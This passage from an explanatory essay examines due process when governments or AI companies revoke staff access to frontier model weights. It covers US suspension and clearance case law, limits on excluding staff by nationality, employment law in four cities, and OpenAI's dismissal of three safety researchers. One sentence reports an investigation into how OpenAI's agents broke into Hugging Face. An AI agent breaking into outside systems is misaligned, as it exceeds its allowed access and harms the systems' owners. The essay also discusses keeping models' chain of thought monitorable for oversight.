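The figures from the earlier example show how much the timing matters. The engineer has an 8% chance of being an offender, a week's suspension costs $20,000, and a theft costs $2 million. If the government holds a hearing first and leaves access open for a week, and an offender would use that week to steal the model, then:

- Expected loss from theft: 0.08 × $2 million = $160,000
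- Most it could save an innocent engineer: 0.92 × $20,000 = $18,400

Now suppose the government suspends the engineer at once and holds the hearing a week later. The suspension lasts ten weeks unless the hearing clears them. The hearing clears 80% of innocent people and wrongly clears 5% of offenders.

- Saving from ending wrong suspensions early: 0.92 × 0.80 × 9 × $20,000 ≈ $132,000
- Expected loss from clearing offenders: 0.08 × 0.05 × $2 million = $8,000

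Even if the hearing costs $5,000, it is worth about $119,000. Judges don't put dollar values on the three factors, but the Supreme Court has reached much the same conclusion in three cases about suspensions and dismissals.

*Cleveland Board of Education v. Loudermill* (1985) concerned a school security guard whose employer dismissed him for not disclosing a felony conviction. State law allowed his dismissal only for cause, but the employer did not hear his side first. The Supreme Court held that the employer should have given him notice of the charge, an explanation of the evidence and a chance to respond before dismissing him, with a fuller hearing afterwards. It added that an employer worried about keeping someone at work in the meantime could suspend them with pay.

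A grand jury indicted James Mallen, the president of an Iowa bank, for making false statements to the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits. The agency suspended him from the bank without a prior hearing. In *FDIC v. Mallen* (1988) the Court unanimously upheld the suspension, even though the law gave the agency up to 90 days after a request to hold a hearing and decide. The indictment showed that the suspicion wasn't baseless, and the public had a strong interest in protecting the bank. In one respect, Mallen's case resembles an AI engineer's more than Loudermill's does, because a government agency was removing him from a private company.

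In *Gilbert v. Homar* (1997), a university suspended one of its police officers without pay on the day other police arrested him in a drug raid. The Court held that the university didn't owe him a hearing first, again because the arrest and charges gave some independent assurance that the suspicion was reasonable. But prosecutors dropped the charges six days after the arrest, and the university didn't hear his side for another 17 days. The Court sent the case back to a lower court to decide whether that was too slow.

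A monitoring alert or an anonymous tip is much weaker evidence than an indictment. If a grand jury's decision justifies a wait of up to 90 days, an alert that is wrong eleven times out of twelve justifies a wait of only a few days. The engineer can't reasonably demand a hearing before the suspension, but should get one within about a week.

Anthropic recently won a case on these principles. In February and March 2026 the Defense Department, now also called the Department of War, labelled the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to drop two limits on military use of its models. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) applied the *Mathews* test in August and ruled that the government should have given the company notice and a chance to reply first. The government mainly feared that Anthropic could disable or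 alter its models during a military operation. Anthropic could not do so because it has no access to a model once the department has deployed it, and the court found that the company could readily have cleared up the misunderstanding.

An official could make a similar technical mistake about an engineer, for instance by misreading log entries from the engineer's AI agent. The engineer could explain the mistake in a short written reply.

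The court accepted that an emergency can justify acting first, for example when a suspected terrorist group might move its money before the government can freeze it. But the government has to show that the particular case is urgent. It could often show this for weights that someone could copy in an afternoon. It would be harder to justify a general restriction on ordinary use of a model that still applied to staff two weeks later without any individual review.

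The issue remains unsettled after this ruling. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation of Anthropic under a different statute and found no constitutional violation, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Both rulings concern a company that wants government contracts, so they are only indirect evidence of how a court would rule in an employee's case.

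### The clearance procedure

An engineer needs a security clearance to work on classified government projects. Revoking a clearance has its own procedure, and courts give the government far more freedom in these cases. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Navy denied a clearance to a labourer at a submarine base because of his criminal record and past drinking problem, then dismissed him because the job required one. The Supreme Court held that the board hearing federal workers' appeals could not review whether the denial was justified, because nobody has a right to a clearance and predicting who might leak secrets is a job for the executive branch. The board could still check whether the job required a clearance and whether the Navy had followed the rules.

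Those rules are fairly generous. President Eisenhower issued Executive Order 10865 in 1960, less than eight months after Greene won his case, to protect people who work for government contractors. President Clinton's Executive Order 12968 (1995) added to them. Together they provide for:

- a written statement of reasons, as detailed as national security allows
- on request, the documents behind the decision, to the extent that public-records and privacy law would allow their release
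- a lawyer, at the person's own expense
- a written reply and a chance to appear in person
- questioning of hostile witnesses, with exceptions such as for secret informants
- a written decision and an appeal, under the 1995 order to a panel of at least three people, two of them from outside the security field

An administrative judge hears the case for most defence contractors' staff. An agency head can personally withhold parts of the procedure if national security requires it. The government can also suspend a clearance during the case, which may take months. An employer with no unclassified work to offer may then dismiss the person before anyone has ruled on the accusation. Separate rules provide some protection against retaliatory clearance decisions.

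Executive Order 10865 also requires that a decision be based on the national interest and in no sense be a finding about the person's loyalty. An AI company could easily make the same distinction when it tells an engineer about a suspension.

Little of this helps the employees who lost access in June. Valuable commercial weights are not automatically classified, so an engineer can work on them without a clearance and lose access without this procedure. The government also normally gives clearances only to US citizens. A foreign engineer, the most likely target of an export order, therefore has less procedural protection than a citizen accused of mishandling military secrets.

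### Limits on excluding people by nationality

A government that worries about foreign staff can check each person or exclude everyone of certain nationalities. The Information reported that officials considered excluding foreign employees from frontier models but dropped the idea from the June executive order after companies objected. The government could still order this, so a cautious company might be tempted to exclude foreign staff on its own initiative.

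US law limits revocations based on nationality or citizenship. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans employment discrimination based on national origin, but the Supreme Court held in *Espinoza v. Farah* (1973) that this doesn't by itself cover citizenship. The Immigration and Nationality Act partly fills that gap by barring employers from hiring or firing based on citizenship status. However, it protects only citizens, refugees, asylees and many permanent residents, and it makes an exception where another law requires the discrimination. An engineer on an H-1B visa generally can't use that provision. Some courts let non-citizens sue under Section 1981, an older civil rights statute that guarantees equal rights to make contracts.

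A company may follow a valid export order, but it shouldn't add restrictions of its own. Suppose an order requires a licence for Iranian citizens and a company responds by revoking access for everyone born in Iran. Some of those people are US citizens, whom export law doesn't treat as foreign persons, so the company couldn't use export law to justify discriminating against them.

Employers have made less obvious versions of this mistake. In 2023 General Motors agreed to pay $365,000 after the Justice Department found that the company had demanded unnecessary documents from non-citizen workers as part of its export checks. The department also sued SpaceX that year, alleging that the company had wrongly treated export law as barring it from hiring refugees and asylees, but dropped the case in 2025.

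The Constitution also restricts the government, though not by much. In *Hampton v. Mow Sun Wong* (1976), the Supreme Court struck down a Civil Service Commission rule that kept non-citizens out of most federal jobs. The Commission had defended the rule partly on foreign-policy grounds, but foreign policy was not its responsibility. President Ford then imposed nearly the same rule by executive order, and lower courts upheld it. Protecting national security through export controls is the Commerce Department's job, so an employee who argued that a nationality rule fell outside the department's responsibilities would probably lose.

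### Exclusion or individual vetting

The case for excluding people by nationality is stronger than its critics sometimes allow. Some governments pressure citizens abroad by threatening their relatives, and even an honest researcher can be vulnerable to that. American investigators may be unable to check someone's background in a hostile country. A nationality rule also works immediately, without intelligence about any individual, and a single theft of weights can't be undone.

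But nationality is a poor guide to who will steal. If 2,000 of the 5,000 staff in the earlier example were foreign persons, and they were three times as likely as their colleagues to be offenders, about 3.3 of the five offenders would be foreign on average. Excluding all 2,000 would remove those offenders along with nearly 600 innocent people for each one, and would leave a third of the offenders inside. The imperfect detector in that example flagged about eleven innocent people for every offender. Nationality would have to be a far better predictor than this for exclusion to compare well with the detector.

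Excluding foreign researchers would also harm the companies that the policy is meant to protect. Rozenshtein warns that these companies would find it very difficult to secure the foreign talent on which American AI depends. Some of the excluded researchers would go to work for foreign competitors and take what they remember with them.

*Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (Khawam and Schnabel, 2026), excerpted by Homeland Security News Wire, argues for vetting by risk instead. It calls for a published framework for foreign employees' access to sensitive systems. The concern is greatest for people who work with weights, source code, powerful unreleased models or evaluations. For example, an evaluation of a model's knowledge of chemical weapons could release controlled information to whoever runs it, even if the model is not controlled. A company could let a foreign engineer work on the public product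 after ordinary checks and reserve deeper vetting for someone who needs to read weights.

National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which the president issued about a week before Lutnick's letter, directs the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies to form partnerships with willing AI companies. The services it lists include help with vetting personnel. This could be valuable because intelligence agencies may know that a foreign service is trying to recruit a particular researcher, which a company has no way to find out.

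If an agency privately tells a company that it has doubts about an engineer, and the company then removes the engineer's access, a court may treat the removal as the company's own decision. The engineer could be harmed as much as by a formal order, but would get neither the clearance procedure nor constitutional due process, even though the government supplied the only evidence.

An agency that gives a company adverse information about an engineer should also supply a summary that the company can show the engineer. If the engineer proves the information wrong, the agency should correct its records and tell the company that it has done so. When the agency can't share even a summary, the company should ask how old the information is and how confident the agency is in it, and should prefer a reversible measure, such as moving the engineer to other work on full pay.

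Individual vetting with these safeguards is the better general policy. A temporary nationality rule could still be justified if the government had specific evidence of an imminent threat and no time to identify the people involved. The rule should cover only the access that creates the danger and expire within days unless an official renews it in writing. War on the Rocks proposes similar limits for emergency action against AI models, including written determinations, strict time limits and judicial review. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* objects that governments and companies have no shared standard for deciding who may use frontier models, and asks what recourse excluded people have.

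The Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act (S. 5601) would give the Pentagon more information about insiders. Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, introduced it on 29 September 2026. The bill went to the Senate Armed Services Committee and was still a proposal in October, according to The Vanguard USA. It would apply to companies that hold or seek at least $100 million in Pentagon AI contracts and that have either spent at least $1 billion on AI research over three years or used a model from a company that has spent that much.

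These companies would have to report their policies on vetting, insider threats and access controls, and recertify the information at least every 90 days. They would also have to report suspected security incidents and notify the Pentagon within 72 hours of anything that posed an acute national security risk.

A 72-hour deadline for reporting to the Pentagon is reasonable when a theft is in progress, but it is dangerous when a company only suspects someone, because fear of missing the deadline may lead the company to report an engineer before checking for an innocent explanation. If the company later clears the engineer, it can't make the Pentagon delete the report. The bill's sponsors could reduce this harm by letting companies report the incident without naming anyone until they have checked the evidence, and by requiring the Pentagon to record the outcome beside the original report.

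## What a private employer owes its staff

Suppose a monitoring tool reports on a Monday evening that a researcher has copied 300 internal files to a personal cloud account. The company suspends the researcher's access that night and sends them home on full pay. The researcher, who joined 14 months ago, says the files are notes and drafts for a conference talk.

No government ordered this suspension, so the constitutional right to due process doesn't apply. The company's obligations to the researcher depend on employment and privacy law where the researcher works. OpenAI and Anthropic have both announced offices in San Francisco, London, Munich and Paris, and those obligations are different in each city.

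### San Francisco: no hearing unless the company promised one

Most American employees work at will, which means either side can end the job at any time without giving a reason. The company could dismiss the researcher on Tuesday morning because of the alert alone, even if the alert is as unreliable as the detector in the earlier example, where only 8% of the people flagged were offenders. It doesn't have to show the researcher the log or listen to the explanation about the talk.

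A contract can limit an employer's right to dismiss staff without cause, and in California a company can make one without meaning to. In *Foley v. Interactive Data* (1988), a manager lost his job after telling the company that his new boss was under FBI investigation for embezzlement. The state's Supreme Court let him argue that almost seven years of promotions, assurances and written termination guidelines amounted to a promise not to dismiss him without good cause. Courts give weight to the at-will statements now found in many employee handbooks, so a researcher with 14 months' service would probably lose the same argument.

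An employee who does have such a promise gets something close to a hearing. In *Cotran v. Rollins Hudig Hall* (1998), the same court held that the employer must have reached a reasonable conclusion in good faith, after an investigation that gave the employee notice of the accusation and a chance to respond. The employer doesn't have to prove that the misconduct happened.

Union agreements usually require just cause for dismissal and let an arbitrator review the decision. Union members can also ask for a representative at an interview they reasonably expect to lead to discipline. Few American AI researchers have either protection.

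Discrimination law protects everyone on the staff, but it restricts the company's reasons for acting, not its procedure. The company can't suspend a researcher born in China for copying files and excuse a colleague born in Ohio who did the same and gave the same explanation. The law applies to lost access as well as lost jobs. In *Muldrow v. City of St. Louis* (2024), a police sergeant was transferred and kept her rank and pay, but lost her FBI status and the car that came with it. The US Supreme Court held that she needed to show only some harm to the terms of her job, not a significant one. Whistleblower statutes also restrict the company's reasons for acting.

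Federal law makes a private employer put its suspicions in writing in one unusual case, when it wants the researcher to take a lie-detector test about a theft. Before the test, the company must give the researcher a statement of what it lost and why it suspects them.

### London: a reasonable belief

British employees can challenge an unfair dismissal in an employment tribunal after a qualifying period of two years, which falls to six months on 1 January 2027, according to the government's *Unfair dismissal rights*. With 14 months' service, the researcher has no ordinary claim if the job ends in December 2026 but has one if it ends in January. A company can't always avoid the change by dismissing someone in December, because the law may add the minimum notice it failed to give and so move the end of the job into January, as Peninsula's *Regulations made that will bring unfair dismissal changes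 into force* explains. The usual time limit for bringing a claim is also six months instead of three for events since 1 October 2026, according to CWU Eastern No5 Branch's *Changes to the Employment Rights Act with effect from 1st October 2026* (2026).

Tribunals judge dismissals for misconduct by a test from *British Home Stores Ltd v Burchell* (1978), in which a department-store chain had dismissed an employee it suspected of dishonesty. The Employment Appeal Tribunal asked three things about the employer:

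1. Did it actually believe the employee was guilty?
2. Did it have reasonable grounds for that belief?
3. Had it investigated as much as was reasonable in the circumstances?

The tribunal doesn't decide whether the employee did what they are accused of, so a company can fairly dismiss a researcher who is innocent. But it can't fairly dismiss one because of an alert that is usually wrong. It would at least have to open the files and ask the conference organisers about the talk.

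Even proof that an employee copied data may not make a dismissal fair. In *Mr D Boucher v Essential Finance Group UK Ltd*, a finance company dismissed an employee for sending clients' personal data to his own email address. The tribunal found the dismissal unfair, though it held him 20% responsible and reduced his award accordingly. Other tribunals don't have to follow that decision, but it suggests that employers should not treat every unauthorised transfer as theft.

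Acas, the public body that helps resolve workplace disputes, sets out the expected procedure in its *Code of Practice on discipline and grievance procedures* (2015). The company should tell the researcher in writing what it thinks they did, normally with copies of the evidence, then hold a meeting where they can answer the allegations and question the evidence. Where practicable, different people should investigate and decide the case. The researcher can bring a colleague or union representative, and can appeal, if possible to a manager not already involved in the case.

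Giving staff "copies of the evidence" doesn't require giving them everything in the file. *J Alom v The Financial Conduct Authority* (2025) concerned an employee whom Britain's financial regulator dismissed for sending a colleague an anonymous, harassing email and for a separate breach of confidence. A cyber security search found no evidence that he sent the email, but an investigator inferred it from details that few other people could have known. The employee complained that he had never seen transcripts of the investigator's interviews with the colleague. The appeal tribunal upheld the dismissal because he had both emails and the investigator's report, and the managers who decided his case hadn't relied on the transcripts. By the same reasoning, an AI company would have to show the researcher which files it thinks they copied and when, but could probably keep its detection rules secret.

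Unfair dismissal will become more expensive for employers on 1 January, when the cap on the main award also ends. Thomson Snell & Passmore's *Unfair Dismissal Reform* (2026) puts the current cap at 52 weeks' pay or £123,543, whichever is lower. If the researcher earns £250,000 and needs 18 months to find similar work, the loss is £375,000. A tribunal can add up to 25% if the company unreasonably ignored the Acas Code, which would bring the award to up to about £469,000.

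Suspension is much easier to justify than dismissal. In the leading case, from 2019, a London council had suspended a teacher, Simone Agoreyo. Devereux Chambers' *Reasonable and proper cause for suspension* explains that the Court of Appeal asked whether the employer had seriously damaged the relationship of trust without reasonable and proper cause. The suspension doesn't have to be necessary, as Crossland Solicitors' *Employment Law Cases* points out. Acas says it should be brief and regularly reviewed, and that the employer should make clear it isn't a punishment. According to Brightmine, the Acas guidance also calls for full pay unless the contract clearly allows otherwise.

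Acas may soon be stricter about suspension. It published a draft new Code in July 2026 and took comments until September. Under the draft, an employer should consider suspending a worker only if the law requires it or if the employer reasonably believes suspension would protect the investigation, the organisation, other staff or the worker, according to DLA Piper's *Acas publishes consultation on updated UK draft Code of Practice*. Suspending a researcher who can read weights or delete logs would easily meet this test. If the researcher can only read internal documents, the company might have to explain why it didn't block downloads instead.

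### Munich: suspicion is enough, but only after a hearing

German law allows a company to dismiss an employee on suspicion of wrongdoing, without proving it, but the company must first hear the employee's side. In *2 AZR 1037/12* (2014), the Bundesarbeitsgericht, Germany's highest labour court, considered the case of a broadcaster's IT technician whom someone had anonymously accused of rigging tenders.

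| Date in December 2010 | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 | The broadcaster receives its internal audit report |
| 8 | It invites the technician to a meeting on the 13th |
| 12 | He says he is in rehabilitation and asks for written questions |
| 14 | It sends ten pages of them, with answers due at noon on the 17th |
| 27 | It dismisses him without having received any answers |

The court held that a hearing should normally take place within a week and must cover specific facts, limited in time and place, that the employee can dispute. An employer that skips the hearing can't rely on the suspicion in court. But the broadcaster hadn't necessarily broken this rule, because an employer that sets a reasonable deadline doesn't always have to wait for an employee who is too ill to answer.

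The company has to act quickly too, because it can dismiss someone without notice only within two weeks of learning the relevant facts. A prompt investigation postpones the start of that period. In the technician's case, the two weeks began on 18 December, the day after his deadline.

In *Ordentliche Verdachtskündigung* (2019), the same court also required a high probability that the suspicion is correct, based on facts the employer can fully prove. An innocent explanation must not fit those facts equally well. An 8% chance falls far short, and if the conference talk is real and the files match it, the company has no case. The company can dismiss without a hearing if it claims to have proved the offence, but then it has to convince the judge that the researcher is guilty.

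The 2019 case began much like the hypothetical one. In May 2013 a carmaker told an employee that it suspected him of leaking an audit report, and he handed over his laptop and passwords. Investigators found a spreadsheet of his fuel purchases on the laptop. On 14 occasions he had charged the company for more fuel than the 93 litres his car's tank was supposed to hold. The carmaker dismissed him four times that year, and the court threw out all four dismissals because the company had not properly consulted the works council or obtained a disability authority's consent. A fifth dismissal, over the fuel rather than the leak, succeeded. His job ended in June 2017, more than four years after he handed over the laptop.

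The carmaker had also taken away his company car. Its car policy allowed this for a gross breach of duty, but the lower court held that suspicion of one wasn't enough, so he won compensation for the car even though he lost the job. An AI company could make the same mistake if its policy allows it to withdraw cluster access "for misconduct" and it does so on suspicion. The policy should also cover investigations.

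A German employee also has a right to do the work, not just to be paid for it. The company can suspend the researcher only if it has an interest that outweighs that right. Protecting trade secrets from someone it has good reason to suspect will usually qualify, but that justification weakens the longer the investigation lasts.

### The works council's say

Staff in Germany can elect a works council to represent them. If there is one, the employer must consult it before every dismissal and give it the reasons, or the dismissal is void, as a court ruling reproduced by Omnilex (2020) confirms. The council has three days to respond to a proposed dismissal without notice and a week in other cases. It can object, as the staff council did in the technician's case, but it usually can't stop the dismissal.

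If the company tells the works council that the offence is proven, it can't later argue mere suspicion in court on the same facts, according to a ruling in Haufe's *Verdachtskündigung. Anhörung des Betriebsrats*. A careful employer therefore presents both the offence and the suspicion as grounds from the start.

The council has more power over monitoring. An employer needs its agreement before introducing technology that can track how staff behave or perform, and a conciliation board decides if they can't agree. This rule covers most of the tools in the earlier sections, including access logs, transfer alerts and automatic lockouts. It slows down a security team that wants a new detector quickly, but it settles what the company may record, and who may read it, before anyone is a suspect. The council can also ask about false alarms while the company can still change the threshold.

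### Paris: an interview first

A French employer considering dismissal must invite the employee to an interview, and the employee can bring someone along. The Labour Code requires five working days between delivery of the invitation and the interview, and two more between the interview and sending a dismissal letter. Saturdays count as working days. If a researcher gets the invitation on Tuesday, the interview can take place the following Tuesday at the earliest, and the dismissal letter can go out that Friday.

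The company can suspend the researcher immediately if the alleged conduct makes that indispensable. It doesn't have to pay them during the suspension, but it owes them the withheld wages unless it dismisses them for serious misconduct.

None of the four systems requires a hearing before a company suspends someone's access.

| | Before suspending the researcher | Before dismissing them |
|---|---|---|
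| California | Nothing, unless the company promised it | Nothing, unless the company promised it |
| UK | Reasonable and proper cause | A reasonable investigation and a meeting, with an appeal afterwards |
| Germany | An interest that outweighs the right to work | A hearing, if the ground is suspicion, and consultation of any works council |
| France | Conduct that makes suspension indispensable | An interview and two waiting periods |

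The difficult case is a researcher who keeps their job but never gets their access back. If they can't do their research without it, the company has in effect demoted them. In Britain they could resign and claim that the company had forced them out. In Germany the company may need their consent to the change, or may have to dismiss them formally while offering them different work. In California they would usually have no claim unless they could show discrimination or another unlawful reason.

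### Personal phones and cloud accounts

The company can search its own laptop fairly freely. The German court held in the 2019 case that an employer doesn't necessarily need a suspicion to open work-computer files that the employee hasn't marked as private. Under European human rights law, employers should tell staff about monitoring beforehand, so a clear policy makes the evidence much safer to use.

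But the 300 files are now in a personal account. Section 980 of California's Labor Code bars employers from demanding passwords to employees' personal "social media", which it defines broadly enough to include email and online accounts. An employer investigating misconduct can still ask for relevant content, so the company can ask the researcher for the files but shouldn't ask for the password.

Investigators also shouldn't use a password they happen to find. In *Pure Power Boot Camp v. Warrior Fitness* (2008), a former employee had left the login details for his private email saved on a work computer, and the employer used them to read his email. A federal court in New York held that this violated the Stored Communications Act.

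Searching a personal phone generally requires the owner's consent or a court order in all four places, and consent means little from someone who fears dismissal. A fairer method is to have an outside examiner compare hashes of the company's files with hashes of the files in the account and report only the matches. The company learns which of its files are there without seeing the researcher's photos or medical letters, but this method won't find files the researcher has edited.

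### Data rights and the automatic lockout

Researchers in London, Munich and Paris can request a copy of the personal data the company holds about them under Article 15 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the UK has kept in amended form. This would include their access logs and any risk score. The company normally has a month to reply and can take two more for complex requests. It can withhold material if disclosing it would harm other people's rights, and UK law also allows it to withhold data if disclosure would hinder the detection of a crime.

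A month is too long to wait when the hearing takes place within a week. The employee in *Alom* requested the interview transcripts under this right during the investigation, and the regulator refused because they were confidential. The right is more useful after the hearing, when the researcher is deciding whether to sue. California's privacy law has given employees there a similar right since 2023, so the San Francisco researcher might get the log, but only after losing the job.

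Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that software makes alone, if they have legal or similarly significant effects. Whether it covers an automatic lockout depends mainly on how long the lockout lasts. If software locks a researcher's account at 9 p.m. and an analyst reviews the lockout at 8 a.m., the researcher loses access only overnight. If nobody reviews it for two weeks, the effect is much more like a suspension. The company would then need one of the article's narrow justifications, and in most cases would have to offer human review and a chance to contest the decision.

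The human review has to be genuine. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled against Uber over drivers whose accounts it had deactivated for suspected fraud, finding that the human involvement was little more than symbolic. An analyst who approves 100 lockouts in an hour spends an average of 36 seconds on each, which would be hard to defend. A company may not escape the rule by calling the software's output a score. In the 2023 *SCHUFA* case, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. The UK loosened its version of Article 22 in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which allows more automated decisions but keeps the rights to human review and to contest the result.

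The EU's AI Act will add duties for some of these tools. According to ActuIA's *HR Tools and Artificial Intelligence*, it classes certain workplace systems as high-risk, including those used to end contracts and monitor performance. The rules for these systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that amendments that took effect on 27 July moved the date to 2 December 2027. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the same date.

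It isn't clear that the Act will apply to a security tool. Software that gives each employee a risk score based on their habits looks much more like monitoring of workers' behaviour than software that blocks any transfer above a set size, so a company that scores its employees this way should expect the Act to apply.

### What contractors and agency workers lack

Researchers who are independent contractors lack most of these protections. They can't claim unfair dismissal in Britain or use the German dismissal rules, and the main US employment discrimination statute doesn't cover them, though Section 1981 still bars racial discrimination in contracts. Their rights come mostly from the contract, which the company probably wrote.

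Agency workers in Britain typically count as "workers" and not employees, according to Mondaq's *Key Employment Law Changes From January 2027*. A worker can bring a companion to a disciplinary meeting but can't claim unfair dismissal. A tribunal also can't add the 25% for a breach of the Acas Code, as Acas (2026) acknowledges. The draft Code mostly uses "worker" where the old one used "employee", but this doesn't extend either right, according to DavidsonMorris's *New Acas Code of Practice on Disciplinary & Grievance Procedures*.

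In Germany an agency worker may have full dismissal protection, but it applies against the agency. The AI company can just send the worker back. The agency then has to decide whether to dismiss someone over a log it has never seen, and it can't hold a proper hearing without specific facts from the AI company. Contracts with agencies should therefore require the AI company to provide those facts.

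Contractors and agency workers in Europe have the same data rights as employees. They can ask the AI company directly for the logs and scores it holds on them, and can challenge a fully automated lockout.

### Should a company promise more than the law requires?

In San Francisco, a company can treat the researcher fairly without promising to in writing, and its lawyers may well advise against such a promise. After *Foley*, written guidelines can become a contract, and a company that misses its own deadline by a day may face a lawsuit from someone who really did steal files. The German carmaker needed more than three years and five attempts to make a dismissal that the courts eventually upheld. Promising to disclose evidence may also show future thieves how the company's detectors work. Discretion is also useful when the suspect might be working for a foreign government, since the company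 may want to say very little for a while.

A company can abandon an unwritten promise of fairness when it is most needed, for instance when the suspect is an unpopular critic of the chief executive. Managers under pressure are also poor judges of whether a case deserves an exception. Researchers who can enforce the promise have a reason to cooperate, and their colleagues have a reason to keep reporting mistakes.

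The cost is modest. At the $5,000 per hearing assumed earlier, 20 suspensions a year would cost $100,000. Many cases wouldn't need a formal hearing, and Acas estimates that resolving a problem informally costs a tenth as much. Google DeepMind, based in London, already does frontier research under British dismissal law. This is some evidence that these duties are compatible with tight security, but it is limited because the duties have mostly not covered staff with less than two years' service.

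On balance, a company should commit itself to a procedure rather than an outcome. It can promise full pay, a specific written reason, a chance to reply within days and a decision by someone who wasn't involved in the suspension. It should also say plainly that access stays off in the meantime, and that if it breaks the promise it will owe money but won't have to restore access. A researcher who is wrongly locked out can then enforce the promise, but a thief can't use a missed deadline to get back to the weights. The promise should also cover agency workers and individual contractors, because they have the least protection without it.

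## Revocation as retaliation

A company can follow a fair procedure and still revoke someone's access to punish them for raising concerns. Whistleblower laws can forbid this even where employment is at will. The best-documented recent dispute of this kind at an AI developer concerns Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed around 1 October 2026.

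### The leak inquiry at OpenAI

*The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal story published by Hindustan Times, gives the fullest account. All three researchers had worked on keeping a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, readable by people. During the summer, Balesni circulated a proposal by Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, that AI companies avoid designs that hide this reasoning. Balesni later helped write a similar proposal inside OpenAI. He says OpenAI authorised him to discuss it with Greenblatt, and that he then sent Greenblatt a version with company secrets removed.

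Korbak also worked with Greenblatt on METR's investigation of how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for the investigation, and METR had contracted Greenblatt to help read the logs. Korbak says the two communicated through OpenAI's internal Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. People inside OpenAI disagreed about the investigation's scope. OpenAI's head of safety research wanted to keep outsiders away from intellectual property, while Korbak worried that METR would see too little.

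On 1 September The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but made less of its thinking visible. Within weeks OpenAI opened an inquiry into the leak. Its security investigators called in the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and asked to see the Signal chats with him. They found that some of the researchers had set their messages to disappear. Greenblatt denies leaking anything confidential to The Information.

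A week later OpenAI called the three to simultaneous meetings at 2 p.m. and dismissed them. Korbak wrote in a post, reproduced by The Indian Express (2026), that a security guard took his badge and walked him out of the building. Simultaneous meetings stop one person from warning the others, which is a sensible precaution whether or not a dismissal is justified.

### Two accounts of the reasons

Korbak says OpenAI told him it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR, which was part of his job. Balesni says he was told on his exit call that he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), an NPR story, quotes both. All three fired employees say they never received a written explanation of what information they had mishandled.

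OpenAI gave Wang, a program manager on its safety team, a different reason for dismissing her. She says it told her she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports Wang's account that the company gave her that access for recruiting. She says she asked for it to be removed nearly a year before her dismissal, but IT never acted on the request. In September, by her account, she opened a sensitive email by mistake and reported it immediately. If she is right, OpenAI could have prevented the incident by acting on her request.

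OpenAI denies retaliation. In a statement on 9 October, it said it had dismissed the researchers for violating "clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that a thorough investigation had confirmed the violations. It also said there had been a significant breach of trust beyond anything in the researchers' letter. The company told NPR that each of the three had violated policies more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It says it encourages critical debate, forgives good-faith mistakes and has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns.

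Both sides agree that OpenAI dismissed the three after an internal investigation and that Wang had access to the executive's email, but they disagree on most of the important points.

| Issue | The researchers | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Motive | It punished them for safety advocacy or outside collaboration | It acted on policy violations |
| Confidential information | They never shared any outside the company | They mishandled sensitive information |
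| Signal | Disappearing messages are good security practice | Signal wasn't approved, but it wasn't the only reason |
| Executive's email | Wang opened one sensitive message by accident | The access itself wasn't the problem |

OpenAI's answer about the email suggests that it objected to something Wang did with the access, but it hasn't described what, and has said it generally keeps individual employment matters private. An employer may also stay silent to protect a secret or avoid a lawsuit, so OpenAI's silence is weak evidence that it has no case. But without details, outsiders can't check the explanation, and if the three really received no specifics, they can't answer the accusation.

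Some of the public evidence favours OpenAI. It had a real leak to investigate and questioned other people too. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that some of the information at issue concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. Companies guard such information closely. Anthropic, for example, withholds its model architecture even from METR. The three had also criticised the company openly for some time without losing their jobs. According to thezvi, Korbak had written publicly that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and very happy to be allowed to say so.

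In the researchers' favour, OpenAI dismissed three prominent advocates of the same safety measure at once, and at least two of them had dealt with outsiders as part of authorised work. It would help most to know what happened to the other people the investigators questioned. The researchers' case would be much stronger if some of those people had also used Signal or mishandled documents and kept their jobs, and much weaker if OpenAI dismissed everyone who did the same things.

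### The letter and its aftermath

On 8 October the researchers published a four-page letter to OpenAI's leadership. They denied being the source of The Information's article and wrote that they had dealt with outsiders "in coordination and discussion with board members and the C-suite", according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. They urged the company to embed outside auditors as promised, keep its models monitorable, preserve open discussion with other safety researchers and set clear rules on working with outside organisations.

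OpenAI said it agreed with the recommendations. Korbak told the Wall Street Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to raise safety concerns or talk to third parties. He has an interest in the dispute and the colleagues are anonymous, but the fear is plausible because staff who don't know which act the three lost their jobs over may avoid lawful acts that resemble it.

Twenty House Democrats wrote to Altman on 29 October. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they asked what the researchers had shared, with whom, and why sharing it justified dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising concerns, and wanted answers by 13 November. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published a reply, and none of the three researchers appears to have sued.

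The researchers had feared that OpenAI would use their dismissals to end its work with METR. That hasn't happened. METR was among the assessors OpenAI announced in November, though the three criticised the terms. According to thezvi, Balesni says outside auditors were still negotiating small improvements in access the week he left.

### Leopold Aschenbrenner

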